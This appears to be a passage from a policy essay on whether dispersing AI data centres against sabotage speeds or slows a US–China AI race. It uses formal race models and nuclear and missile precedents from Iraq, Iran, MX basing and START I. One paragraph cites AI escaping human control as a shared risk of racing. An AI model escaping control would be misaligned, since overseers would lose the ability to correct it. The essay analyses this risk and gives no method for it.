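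## How dispersal can speed up the race, and when it slows it

A rival that gives up hope of destroying a state's compute may build more of its own. Dispersal can speed up AI development on both sides by removing the threat of sabotage, adding chips that work in peacetime, hiding how much compute a state has, bringing in public money and making secrets harder to keep. It can also slow a project down, because scattered chips do less work and protection costs money. The best-known mathematical models of technology races don't include dispersal, so any conclusions about it drawn from them are inferences.

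### Losing the threat of sabotage

Under MAIM, the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, a state refrains from a bid for dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project. Dispersal weakens that expectation. For example, a project might cost 60 and be worth 100 to its owner if completed. With an even chance of sabotage, it is worth 50 on average, so the owner has no reason to start. If dispersal cuts the chance of sabotage to 10 per cent, the average rises to 90 and the project goes ahead.

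*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) describes a similar effect called risk compensation. In its model, making a powerful technology somewhat safer can tempt rivals to use it instead of a weaker version that they understand better. In one example, both states always use the strongest version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of ending in disaster. Above 20 per cent, it becomes possible for both to hold off while one of them is ahead. The model is about accidents, not attacks, but a state whose data centres are safer from attack might take on riskier projects for the same reason.

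This matters only if the threat of sabotage holds anyone back, which Mazarr doubts. He thinks the United States and China each have too many targets for the other to hit without nuclear weapons, and he notes that both are investing very rapidly. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could block the attack.

The possibility of sabotage gives an exposed state a reason to hurry. If saboteurs have a 20 per cent chance of wrecking a project in any given year, a four-year project has a 41 per cent chance of finishing, and a two-year crash programme has a 64 per cent chance. If dispersal reduces the yearly chance of sabotage to 2 per cent, these figures rise to 92 and 96 per cent, so the state gains very little by rushing.

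Dispersal speeds up the race if fear of sabotage would otherwise have kept a state from starting. It may slow the race if the state would have gone ahead anyway and tried to finish before it could be sabotaged. Neither government currently acts as though it expects sabotage, so both effects are probably small.

### Insurance that works in peacetime

Unlike spare warheads, which sit unused until there is a war, spare chips can train models every day. A state that buys extra compute in case of attack therefore expands its AI programme straight away.

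Take a state that wants 100 units of compute to survive a strike and expects to keep 40 per cent of what it has. It must build

100 / 0.4 = 250

If scattering the chips costs 15 per cent of their efficiency, in peacetime they do the work of

250 × 0.85 ≈ 212

A rival with 100 units on a single campus now faces a programme more than twice the size of its own. The rival may accept that most of the extra compute is insurance against a first strike, but it still has to compete with the whole programme.

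If the rival also wants 100 units to survive, it builds 250 as well, and the buildup can end there. Neither side has gained a lead, but together they now do the work of 425 units instead of 200, so both are getting closer to building the systems that each fears the other will have.

If each state wants to keep, after a strike, as much compute as its rival has in peacetime, only a shortage of chips, power or money would stop the build-up. If 40% of its compute would survive, a state facing 100 units builds 250. Its rival then builds 625, and the first state needs more than 1,500. Each reply is 1/s times as large as the build-up that provoked it, where s is the share that survives, so the replies always grow because s is always less than 1. Jervis expected a build-up to taper off only when each reaction was smaller than the increase before it.

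A rival can also respond by adding missiles, but this too leads the owner to build more compute. If the extra missiles cut the expected survival rate from 40 to 30 per cent, the owner needs 333 units instead of 250 for 100 to survive. In peacetime, those 333 units do the work of 283.

The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that the state would not otherwise have bought the extra 150 units. Companies in the United States buy chips to sell AI services, and they may well own 250 units before any official considers the risk of a missile strike. The government then only needs to ensure that the units are far enough apart, which adds no capability and even reduces it slightly. Other kinds of protection, such as spare transformers and a second fibre network, add no compute. More compute also doesn't speed up progress proportionally, because research depends on ideas and staff as well.

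So a state speeds up the race when it buys chips as insurance against a first strike that the market would not have bought, and then runs them. This is more likely where the government directs investment in AI, or where a country's programme is small enough to fit on a few campuses.

If dispersal makes computing less efficient, a state has some reason to buy more chips even if it doesn't want to gain on its rival. Frelinger and Mueller, for instance, want resilience that does not disrupt American technological progress. If the efficiency loss is a fraction f, the state needs 1/(1 − f) times as many chips to keep its old pace. A 15 per cent loss would require about 18 per cent more chips. A rival that counted the chips but didn't know about the loss would wrongly conclude that the state's effective computing power had grown.

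### When chips, power or money run short

Dispersal slows a state's AI project if the state cannot get more chips and has to spread the ones it has. If spreading them cuts their efficiency by 15 per cent, a training run that took 100 days takes about 118. If well-placed sites with good fibre lose only 5 per cent, as in the plan to link 23 American sites, the delay is about five days.

Protection can also use money that would otherwise buy chips. Suppose the budget would pay for 100 units on one campus, but extra buildings, guards and network links make each unit a fifth more expensive. The state can then afford 83 units, which do the work of about 71 on a single campus. A fibre network would reduce chip purchases only slightly, while burying a large data centre would probably reduce them a great deal.

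When electricity is the limit, dispersal can speed up a project without any new chips. If a state owns 100 units but can connect only 60 of them at its best site, moving the rest to places with spare power raises the work done from 60 to 85.

| Case (invented numbers) | Compute owned | Work done in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| One campus with enough power | 100 | 100 |
| Dispersed, with enough extra for 100 to survive | 250 | 212 |
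| Dispersed, after the rival adds missiles | 333 | 283 |
| Dispersed, with no more chips to buy | 100 | 85 |
| Dispersed, with a fixed budget | 83 | 71 |
| One campus with power for only 60 units | 100 | 60 |
| Dispersed to sites with enough power | 100 | 85 |

Which of these shortages matters most in 2026 seems to vary by country. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, model how a state's AI capacity grows, with AI chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff as possible limits. In their model, growth in one input creates a shortage of another, which the state then tries to relieve by investing. Some investments take longer than others to produce results. A state with plenty of chips can grow for a while and then stall because it lacks the electricity or cooling water to run them. The model is qualitative and has no measurements yet, so it can explain why the main shortage changes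 over time but can't identify the current one.

In the United States, electricity seems to be the tightest limit, judging by the reasons companies give for splitting training runs across sites. China can supply more power to a single site but has trouble getting the best chips, and Russia's shortage of chips is worse. Money seems to limit the leading American companies less than electricity or chips do, though that could change if investors lost confidence.

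If this is right, dispersal would tend to speed up an American project and slow a Chinese one. If both states dispersed at the same time and for the same defensive purpose, the American lead would widen. Chinese leaders might reasonably see an agreement for both sides to disperse as a bad deal. This could reverse within a few years if China made enough good chips of its own or American utilities caught up with demand.

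A chip shortage also discourages a state from dispersing alone. The state would be safer from attack but would fall behind, doing 85 units of work to its rival's 100. If both dispersed, each would drop to 85 and neither would fall behind. A fixed supply of chips therefore slows the race only if states fear attack enough to accept the lost work, or if each can see that the other is dispersing too.

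### Sites that a rival cannot count

When states can't tell what a rival has or plans to do with it, they assume the worst and build up their own forces. In her essay for Kreps and colleagues, Kreps applies this part of the security dilemma to AI. She expects it to be more severe than with nuclear weapons because there are no missiles to count and most progress happens in private code, data and computing clusters.

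Secret dispersal would add to the uncertainty. Suppose an intelligence service has found 100 units of a rival's compute and cannot rule out another 150. A cautious government plans for 250, although the true figure may be 100. When the rival sees the resulting construction, it concludes that it is in a race and starts building the extra sites it had been wrongly suspected of hiding. The size of this uncertainty would depend on how well outsiders can detect data centres.

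*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race to use a powerful and dangerous military technology, comparing cases in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. States in the model choose between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which protects everyone. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into performance, which raises the risk, while a state that learns it is far behind may give up and let the other win, which lowers the risk. Hidden sites make overestimates easier. They also let a losing state go on hoping that its rival is weaker than it looks, or bluff about its own strength.

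However, more information does not always calm a race. A state that discovers its rival is only just behind has good reason to hurry, whereas it might have relaxed if it were still guessing. AI capabilities are also so hard to judge that a government could know the location of every chip in China and still misjudge what Chinese laboratories were doing with them.

These objections weaken the case against secrecy but don't remove it. Compute is one of the few parts of an AI programme that outsiders can see, so hiding it deprives a rival of much of the little it knows. But a rival's worst-case planning speeds up the race only if the rival can respond, and a state that cannot buy more chips can't match hidden sites, even if it fears them as much as any other state would.

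The danger is greatest if no full race has begun. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, a secret American building programme might create the competitor it was meant to guard against. An open programme of the same size would leave Chinese planners with less to guess about.

### Public money and the armed forces

Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects a powerful private sector to resist protection because it reduces efficiency, unless the government convinces companies that it is necessary. A government that wants dispersed compute will therefore probably have to pay for it, through subsidies, military contracts or cheap land and power.

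Once a state starts dispersing its AI computing, more people depend on the programme. Contractors want more orders, regions want to keep their data centres, and the armed forces come to rely on the computing. Officials who would have let a company cancel an unprofitable project may be unwilling to cancel one they have described as vital to national defence. An attack can also lead a state to expand a programme, as when Iraq put more people and money into its nuclear programme after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

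In Clancy and Naugle's model, government attention drives part of the race. When a rival's AI power grows, a government directs more electricity, water, staff and infrastructure to AI, and the rival does the same. American politicians were already considering a large state programme before any data centre came under attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Dispersal could let a government present such a programme as defensive, which is easier to justify in public than a plan to dominate.

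State involvement can also make a programme easier to stop. Kreps warns that companies have different timetables and incentives from governments, which makes it harder for governments to signal restraint or coordinate with each other. A government that owns or pays for much of the compute can order a pause and show its rival that it has done so. No company in a competitive market could give a rival state that assurance. The government can also attach safety conditions to its funding.

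Whether dispersal speeds up or slows the race depends largely on when the government decides what limits it wants. If it writes them into the first contracts, it gains control over projects it could previously only watch, but if it waits until the money is spent, it will have to impose them on its own contractors and generals.

Public money also raises the cost of staying in the race, which could tempt a state to end it early by gambling on an immature technology. Stafford and colleagues think this would be rare, and say it is hard to find a single historical case in which research alone imposed an unsustainable burden. Producing weapons and maintaining standing armies have done so more often. Dispersed compute with guards, air defences and duplicate power supplies would shift some of the cost of AI from research towards upkeep, so the temptation might be less rare than they expect.

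### Leaks and narrower leads

Every new site needs staff and often holds a complete copy of the model. If each site has a 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in a given year, four sites have about an 8 per cent chance of at least one, and forty sites have about 55 per cent. A rival that steals the model avoids the cost of training it, so the rival moves faster and the leader's advantage shrinks.

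Security at the concentrated sites may already be too poor for dispersal to matter much. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Brundage cites RAND's finding that the leading American companies are years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. If each site has a 50 per cent chance of a leak, the chance of a leak from at least one of four sites is already 94 per cent. A state could also limit the damage from leaks by keeping its newest models at a few well-guarded sites and sending only older ones to the rest, but it would then be concentrating the work it most wanted to protect.

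Brundage thinks rival states would stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by how much compute they have to adapt and run the models they steal. Spare compute and leaks therefore reinforce each other. A state that has built 250 units of compute for protection can put a stolen model to use much sooner than a state with 100.

Not every state would respond to easier theft by racing. Mueller suggests that China might follow a "fast follower" strategy, letting American companies lead and expecting to make better practical use of their discoveries. Leaks would make that strategy cheaper, giving Chinese leaders less reason to fund the most expensive research themselves or to attack the laboratories doing it. American companies might invest less in discoveries they expected to lose, or hurry to profit from each one before rivals copied it.

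### What models of the race assume

Formal models have been built to test whether narrower leads make a race more dangerous, and the two best suited to the question give conflicting results. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the more the winner has given up, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms everyone.

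With two teams that know each other's capability, the leader's best choice of safety is

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

Here Δ is the leader's lead and s is its safety level, so the chance of disaster if it wins is 1 − s. The enmity e runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind losing, to 1, where losing would be as bad as a disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard could overtake it by taking a slightly larger risk, and would prefer that to losing. With an enmity of 0.6, a lead of 0.3 allows the leader a safety level of 0.5. If leaks halve the lead, the safety level drops to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

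In this model, leaks from dispersed sites are bad for everyone. Spare compute makes the race safer while only one side has it, because it widens the lead, but the benefit disappears when the rival catches up. *Racing to the Precipice* also finds that more teams and more enmity between them increase the danger, and that teams take more risks the more they know about each other. That last result suggests hidden compute might make a race safer, which contradicts the usual worry that it leads rivals to plan for the worst case.

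Stafford and colleagues model two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, the states can use it immediately or wait until they understand it better. They can also choose a weaker version that carries less risk. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can use the technology without any danger of disaster.

A close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A state that is far behind gives up, but one that is less far behind can still win, though only by using technology it barely understands. If that second state catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so it takes more care. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds this pattern when the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly capable. When hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak, catching up makes the race more dangerous.

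A leak could therefore reduce the risk between two bitter and capable rivals, yet increase it by giving a chance of winning to a third state that previously had none. Stafford and colleagues expect greater openness to have both effects. They add that a state that knows its advantage is temporary has an incentive to take larger risks immediately to exploit it.

Neither model lets a state sabotage or destroy its rival's equipment, so neither can show what happens when dispersal removes that option. Stafford and colleagues also assume that each state sees the other's level of knowledge at the start of every period, which secret sites would make less likely. They give both states the same fixed chance of advancing, at no cost, whereas dispersal could raise or lower that chance and would cost money.

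Of these assumptions, the fixed rate of progress may matter most. If a state has a 25 per cent chance of reaching the next level in each period, it has to wait four periods on average. If spare compute doubles the chance to 50 per cent, the average wait falls to two periods, so the state gives up less by waiting. But in the model, progress means better understanding. If extra compute makes systems more powerful without helping anyone to understand them, states would have stronger technology to gamble with, and a safer alternative would not arrive any sooner.

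Emery-Xu and his co-authors add a reason to favour dispersal on both sides. In their model, a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. If a leader can use a brief advantage to destroy its rival's compute, even a small lead may decide the race. If the rival's compute would survive, the leader has to stay ahead for much longer, and being slightly behind is less frightening. Both states need compute that would survive for this benefit to hold, and the benefit would be small if the leader could dominate its rival without attacking the data centres.

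### The argument for going faster

Kreps argues that a faster AI race could be more stable, although most people who fear the race want to slow it down. She sees the main danger in the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. Similar uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, which leaves a lot of time for mistakes. If it came sooner and governments could see it coming, they would have fewer chances to misjudge the situation.

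She also expects AGI, once it exists, to help prevent crises. A government could use it to estimate how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new military doctrine, or how much damage sanctions would do. If rivals tested their plans on systems with shared methods, they might at least agree about the likely consequences. She admits that such systems could still make errors and that officials might trust them too much.

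She favours speed only on the assumption that governments and competing companies can see enough to follow progress, such as test results, the scale of training runs and the compute involved. Open dispersal with many new chips could meet that condition and bring AGI sooner. Secret dispersal might also bring it sooner, but rivals would understand less about what was happening, so the dangerous period would become shorter but more dangerous. If chips were scarce, secret dispersal would slow progress as well as hide it, which on her view is the worst combination.

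Brundage, writing in the same volume, sees speed itself as the danger. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies under which they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. He reports that outside testers typically had a few days or weeks with a new model in 2025, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. Better testing procedures explain part of the change, and he thinks competition does too. This evidence concerns companies rather than states, but the same companies would run most of the dispersed compute in the United States.

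Brundage and Kreps also disagree about timing. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, little of Kreps's long uncertain period is left to shorten, and new data centres would not be built in time to affect it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept many of the assumptions behind racing but still reject it. They say its supporters see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. If one state races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. The authors stress that only the order of these numbers matters.

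They reply that racing creates dangers the winner would also face, including AI that escapes human control, misuse of AI by whoever holds it, and preventive war. The table adds such a danger by subtracting 1.5 from each state's payoff whenever either state races.

| A state's choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, without the shared danger | 3 | 0 |
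| Race, without the shared danger | 4 | 2 |
| Hold back, with the shared danger | 3 | −1.5 |
| Race, with the shared danger | 2.5 | 0.5 |

With the shared danger included, racing is still the best choice only against a rival that also races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise allow that racing may be warranted if the opponent is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a state's own behaviour influences its opponent's. Root reaches a related result with RAND's game models, in which adding risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

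With these payoffs, a state in this position should race if it thinks the probability that its rival will race is above 20 per cent. If the shared loss is 3 instead of 1.5, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Leaders who take the common danger more seriously can therefore hold back despite more doubt about what a rival is building.

Supporters of racing also argue, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report, that researchers learn to control advanced AI mainly by studying it, so slower progress would delay safety research too. If that is true, the extra compute in dispersed sites could help with safety as much as with capability. But the state would have to assign that compute to safety research, and a government that had bought 250 units because it feared its rival would be under pressure to use them to stay ahead.

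Dispersal can change a rival's beliefs about a state as well as the state's capabilities. A state that adds few chips, declares its sites and explains the efficiency it is giving up provides some evidence that it wants protection. A state that doubles its compute in secret gives a rival good reason to put the probability of a race above either threshold, even if its leaders want only to survive an attack. Kreps suggests that governments could use records of compute, audits of hardware and patterns of energy use to show restraint without intrusive inspections. Those methods are easiest to apply to a few enormous campuses, which a state afraid of attack would be trying to replace.

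## What happened when nuclear programmes and missiles were dispersed

No state has yet finished dispersing its AI compute to survive an attack, so the nearest evidence comes from nuclear programmes and missile forces. Iraq, Iran and the Soviet Union all spread out, buried or moved nuclear facilities or missiles that a rival might want to destroy, and the United States planned to. There are few cases to learn from. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann surveys the times states bombed nuclear facilities or considered it, and notes that such attacks are relatively rare. In each case below, much else changed besides the number of sites, so the effect of dispersal is hard to isolate.

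### Iraq after the attack on Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, before it started up. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium, the other main way to obtain material for a bomb, and did the work in secret at undeclared sites.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to write a history of this programme. She concludes that the attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, but also forced it to take a harder and slower technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet within a decade Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons.

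The best-known figures for the programme's growth come from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected in the 1990s. He told CNN in 2003 that it grew from 400 scientists and technicians and a $400 million investment before the attack to 7,000 people and $10 billion afterwards. Other Iraqi scientists have disputed parts of his testimony, and he was arguing for an American invasion at the time. The programme had also been growing for years by the time it reached the size he gave, and some of that growth might have happened without the attack.

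Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that Israel's attack on the Osiraq reactor delayed Iraq's nuclear programme much. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for a weapon, and he thinks outsiders would probably have noticed if Iraq had tried. The Israeli research institute INSS defends the attack in *The Begin Doctrine*, which also covers Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007. INSS argues that both programmes fell behind by far more than technical delays would explain, but accepts that Israel's enemies learned from the attacks and made later targets harder to hit.

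The dispute is mostly about what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor, which archival evidence can't settle. Iraq still had no bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991, so the attack may have delayed one. But if Braut-Hegghammer is right that Iraq had no weapons programme in 1981, any delay was to a threat that the attack had partly caused. An attack doesn't always provoke a bigger effort, though. Syria is not known to have rebuilt its programme after it was attacked.

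Iraq's programme probably grew because Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb more after 1981 and could pay for it. Spreading out and hiding the work probably slowed his engineers. They had to buy equipment covertly, and they relied heavily on an enrichment method from the 1940s that the United States had long abandoned. They also began building a near copy of their main enrichment plant at a second site before the first was working properly. A state that moves its chips to forty sites before anyone attacks it would face similar difficulties but might not gain the same motive to expand.

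Secrecy protected the Iraqi sites well. American planners began the Gulf War with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than twenty, according to the US Air Force's survey of the war. Those inspectors had powers that Iraq was forced to accept after its defeat. In the 1980s, inspectors had visited only the sites Iraq declared and found nothing wrong, while secret work went on elsewhere. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from the journal *International Security*, warns that an attack may halt a programme for a time but can also drive it underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

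### Iran's buried sites and the missing uranium

Iran dispersed and buried its enrichment plants before anyone bombed them. It built large underground halls at Natanz and a smaller plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. It hid both until outsiders exposed them, Natanz in 2002 and Fordow in 2009. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, then visited both plants for years, even though the plants were dispersed and buried. Iran restricted the inspectors' work from 2021, but they could still measure how much enriched uranium it had.

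In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and a complex at Isfahan. The International Atomic Energy Agency's last estimate was that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent that weapons usually need. Five months after the attacks, the agency still had no access to this uranium, according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium*. It said it had "lost continuity of knowledge", meaning it could no longer trace the uranium from one check to the next.

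Attempts to restore inspection failed. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on a way to resume checks at the damaged sites. According to IAEA (2026), the agency reminded Iran on 7 November of its duty to report "without delay" on those sites and the material in them. After the agency's board passed a critical resolution later that month, Iran declared the agreement terminated. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran had taken no steps to carry it out. Iran told the agency in a letter of 2 February 2026 that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

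The International Atomic Energy Agency's report of 27 February 2026, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, came out shortly before a new war. According to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, Iran had four declared enrichment facilities, but the agency had no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium and could not confirm whether Iran had stopped enriching.

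The IAEA's next report came after three months of war, which the attackers had fought partly to keep Iran from building a bomb, but the agency's overall assessment had hardly changed. According to Shafaq News, which carried a Reuters account, the unverified uranium would be enough for about ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* adds that inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in June 2025. They had not checked the stockpile for nearly a year.

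The agency cannot tell whether Iran moved the uranium to a secret workshop or whether much of it lies under rubble or behind blocked tunnels. In either case, the agency cannot account for the material.

The attacks probably slowed production. Iranian officials said that damage at Natanz and Fordow had stopped enrichment, and the Arms Control Association reports no evidence against this. But although the attackers destroyed enrichment machines whose location they knew, they lost track of the enriched uranium, which they feared most. The equivalent for compute would be to destroy a data centre after its owner had copied the finished model elsewhere.

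Building a second plant inside a mountain, at Fordow, made Iran's programme harder to attack but probably did not speed it up, since a larger hall at Natanz would have been simpler. Fordow's main halls were so deep that Israel had no bomb likely to reach them, and its best hope of destroying them was help from the United States. That may have delayed an attack for years, but it did not prevent one. The missing uranium then gave Iran's enemies another reason to attack but no clear target.

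Iran's nuclear programme was dispersed and buried, but inspectors could still visit its sites and weigh the material there until the bombing in June 2025. Afterwards, Iran refused access, partly on the grounds that the sites had been attacked. Satellites couldn't make up for the lost inspections at buried sites, because they can photograph a tunnel entrance but can't see what is inside. This suggests that a state can disperse its AI data centres and still let others check them, until someone uses the declared locations as a list of targets.

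### Two hundred missiles in 4,600 shelters

Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy American silos, so in 1979 the Carter administration chose an Air Force plan to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. The MX was a new intercontinental missile with ten warheads. The plan would have allowed the missiles to be counted from the start while keeping their locations hidden.

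*MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains how the plan would have worked. Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters, about a mile apart. A large truck would visit each shelter, leaving the missile in one and decoys in the other 22. If Soviet planners couldn't tell the decoys from the missile, they would have to attack every shelter, using at least 23 warheads to destroy a missile that carried ten. The US Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) says the design was meant to make the attacker use more warheads than it destroyed, and reports that Congress had approved the 4,600 shelters.

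The Soviet Union also had to be able to count the missiles, because the two sides had agreed on limits in the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), which the United States never ratified. Large earth barriers would close off each cluster, so that nobody could bring in a second missile without moving them in view of satellites. The Americans could also open view ports in the shelters to show what was inside, and the truck could then move the missile and decoys around again. Soviet analysts would know that each cluster held one missile, but what they learned about its location would soon be out of date.

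GAO's *The MX Weapon System* (1981), by Congress's auditors, judged that the main verification method should already prevent extra missiles from going undetected, and that some of the other features, especially the view ports, seemed unnecessary. Making the decoys convincing was harder. They had to match the missile in everything a sensor might detect, including the amount and position of magnetic metal. The Office of Technology Assessment called this the equivalent of a new technology and warned that a single discovery by Soviet scientists could expose all the missiles at once.

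Even perfect decoys would fail if the Soviet Union could fire enough warheads. OTA wanted 100 missiles to survive. With one missile to every 23 shelters, 2,300 shelters therefore had to survive. If W is the number of warheads aimed at the system, and each has an 85 per cent chance of destroying its shelter, the number of shelters needed is

S = 2,300 + 0.85 × W

OTA thought the Soviet Union could aim 7,000 warheads at the system by 1990 and 12,000 by 1995. The costs below are in 1980 dollars and include ten years of operation.

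| Soviet warheads aimed at the system | Shelters needed | MX missiles | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 4,600 | 200 | $43.5 billion |
| 7,000 | 8,250 | 360 | $62.4 billion |
| 12,000 | 12,500 | 550 | $82.6 billion |

If the United States had stopped at 4,600 shelters and the Soviet Union had fired 7,000 warheads, aiming one at every shelter and using the rest as second shots, only about 17 of the 200 missiles would have survived. To keep 100 missiles, the United States would have needed to spend another $19 billion, or about $4.4 million for each of the extra 4,300 Soviet warheads. A Soviet warhead may well have cost less than that, particularly if it went on an existing missile.

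*Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options* (1981), the OTA study's chapter on arms control, concludes that the shelters would give the Soviet Union "a strong incentive" to add warheads. It also argues that they would make the build-up harder to end. The United States could not stop building shelters until it had more of them than the Soviet Union had warheads to fire at them, and the Soviet Union might not stop adding warheads until it saw that the United States had stopped building. Other ways of protecting the MX, such as small submarines, did not have this drawback, because an attacker cannot defeat a hidden submarine just by adding one more warhead.

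According to OTA, building shelters very quickly might instead have convinced the Soviet Union that adding warheads was pointless. The extra shelters would then have proved unnecessary, but the United States would have learned this only after paying for them. It would also have had to decide by 1983 or 1984 how many to build, years before it knew how many warheads the Soviet Union would have in 1990. A government that disperses data centres faces a similar problem, because substations take years to build and a rival can change its missile orders in the meantime.

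The shelters would also have depended on diplomacy. A limit on Soviet warheads would have let the United States settle on a number of shelters, so Soviet negotiators could have demanded large concessions in return for agreeing to a limit. They could also have objected to the shelters themselves, which they regarded as fixed launchers that SALT II would forbid. The United States held that a shelter could not launch anything without the equipment that travelled with the missile.

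OTA also worried that if the Soviet Union copied the design, it could secretly stockpile missiles and then quickly move them into empty shelters that already had roads, communications and crews. Inspectors would have had little warning, even if they had counted the missiles correctly the day before. Buildings with spare power, cooling and empty racks pose much the same risk for dispersed compute. They would help a state recover after an attack, but they would also let it install a hidden stock of chips within weeks.

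When the Reagan administration took office in 1981, it supported the MX missile but was uneasy about the politics of the shelters. That March the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, set up a panel to review the alternatives, according to *MX Deployment*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Reagan abandoned the shelters in October, by which time many people in Nevada and Utah opposed them. OTA expected construction to bring in as many as 250,000 people and thought it might ruin thousands of square miles of grazing land. GAO could not say how large the system would finally be or what it would cost, because without a treaty nobody could predict the number of Soviet warheads. The Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles in existing silos, although the shelters had been proposed because those silos were vulnerable.

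The United States never built the shelters, so the Soviet Union never had to respond to them. OTA's prediction of a longer build-up is therefore untested and rests on calculation and on Soviet behaviour in the 1970s. OTA acknowledged that the Soviet Union might respond to the MX by protecting its own missiles instead of adding warheads. The Soviet Union did deploy mobile missiles from 1985, but several kinds of accurate American missiles, not just the MX, gave it reason to do so.

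### Soviet mobile missiles under START I

Soviet mobile missiles travelled on large trucks and trains. They were hard to hit and hard to count because their locations were not known. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, dealt with this by requiring the launchers to stay in small, declared areas most of the time but allowed them to scatter in an emergency.

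The *START Treaty* (full text from the US Department of State) required truck-mounted launchers to be based in "restricted areas" of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. Each restricted area lay inside a "deployment area" of up to 125,000 square kilometres, a little smaller than England. Launchers could leave the restricted area only for routine movements, relocations or dispersals, and the deployment area only for relocations or in an emergency. The treaty also limited the number of garages, so that no base had room for more than the declared number of launchers.

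If a warhead disabled every launcher within three kilometres, it would cover about 28 square kilometres, so one warhead could disable all ten launchers in a restricted area. By the same rough calculation, covering the whole deployment area would take more than 4,400 warheads. A well-informed attacker would need fewer, because heavy trucks have to use roads and firm ground, but still a great many. The Soviet Union accepted that its launchers would be easy to find on an ordinary day because it could make them very hard to find in a crisis.

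The counting rules covered the missiles from the factory onwards. Each missile for a mobile launcher had its own identifier, and inspectors could keep a permanent watch at the factories that made them. Either side could demand up to seven open displays a year. For a display of truck-mounted launchers, the other side had 12 hours to open the garage roofs at the chosen areas and leave the launchers in view of satellites. Inspectors could also visit a suspect site to check that nobody was secretly assembling missiles there. Both sides could still use camouflage at missile bases and in deployment areas, which let them hide where their launchers were without hiding how many they had.

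The treaty allowed each side to practise scattering its mobile missiles no more than twice in two years, for up to 30 days each time. Afterwards, inspectors could count the launchers that had returned and those that had not. An "operational dispersal", meant for a real emergency, could last any length of time and involve any number of weapons. During one, a state could suspend most notifications and all inspections, but it had to announce when the dispersal began and ended. Inspections resumed four days after it ended, and the other side could make two extra requests for displays.

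These rules did more to prevent dispersal from driving an arms race than the MX shelters would have. START I capped warheads on mobile missiles at 1,100 and total warheads at 6,000, so the Soviet Union could make its missiles safer without being free to build more. The number of warheads on both sides fell in the 1990s, in large part because the Cold War had ended and Russia lacked money. START I shows that two rivals can count mobile weapons and reduce their forces at the same time, but not that they would do so in the middle of an arms race.

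Nobody attacked the dispersed missiles, but nobody attacked the missiles in silos either, so this is little evidence that dispersal deterred an attack. There is still reason to expect some benefit, because OTA argued that neither side has to use survivable missiles early for fear of losing them. Scattering the launchers could also have caused alarm. OTA warned that if the MX were carried on aircraft, a mass take-off in a crisis might look to Soviet leaders like preparation for an attack. Dozens of missile trucks leaving their garages could have looked much the same to Americans, especially once inspections had stopped.

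### Where the comparison with compute fails

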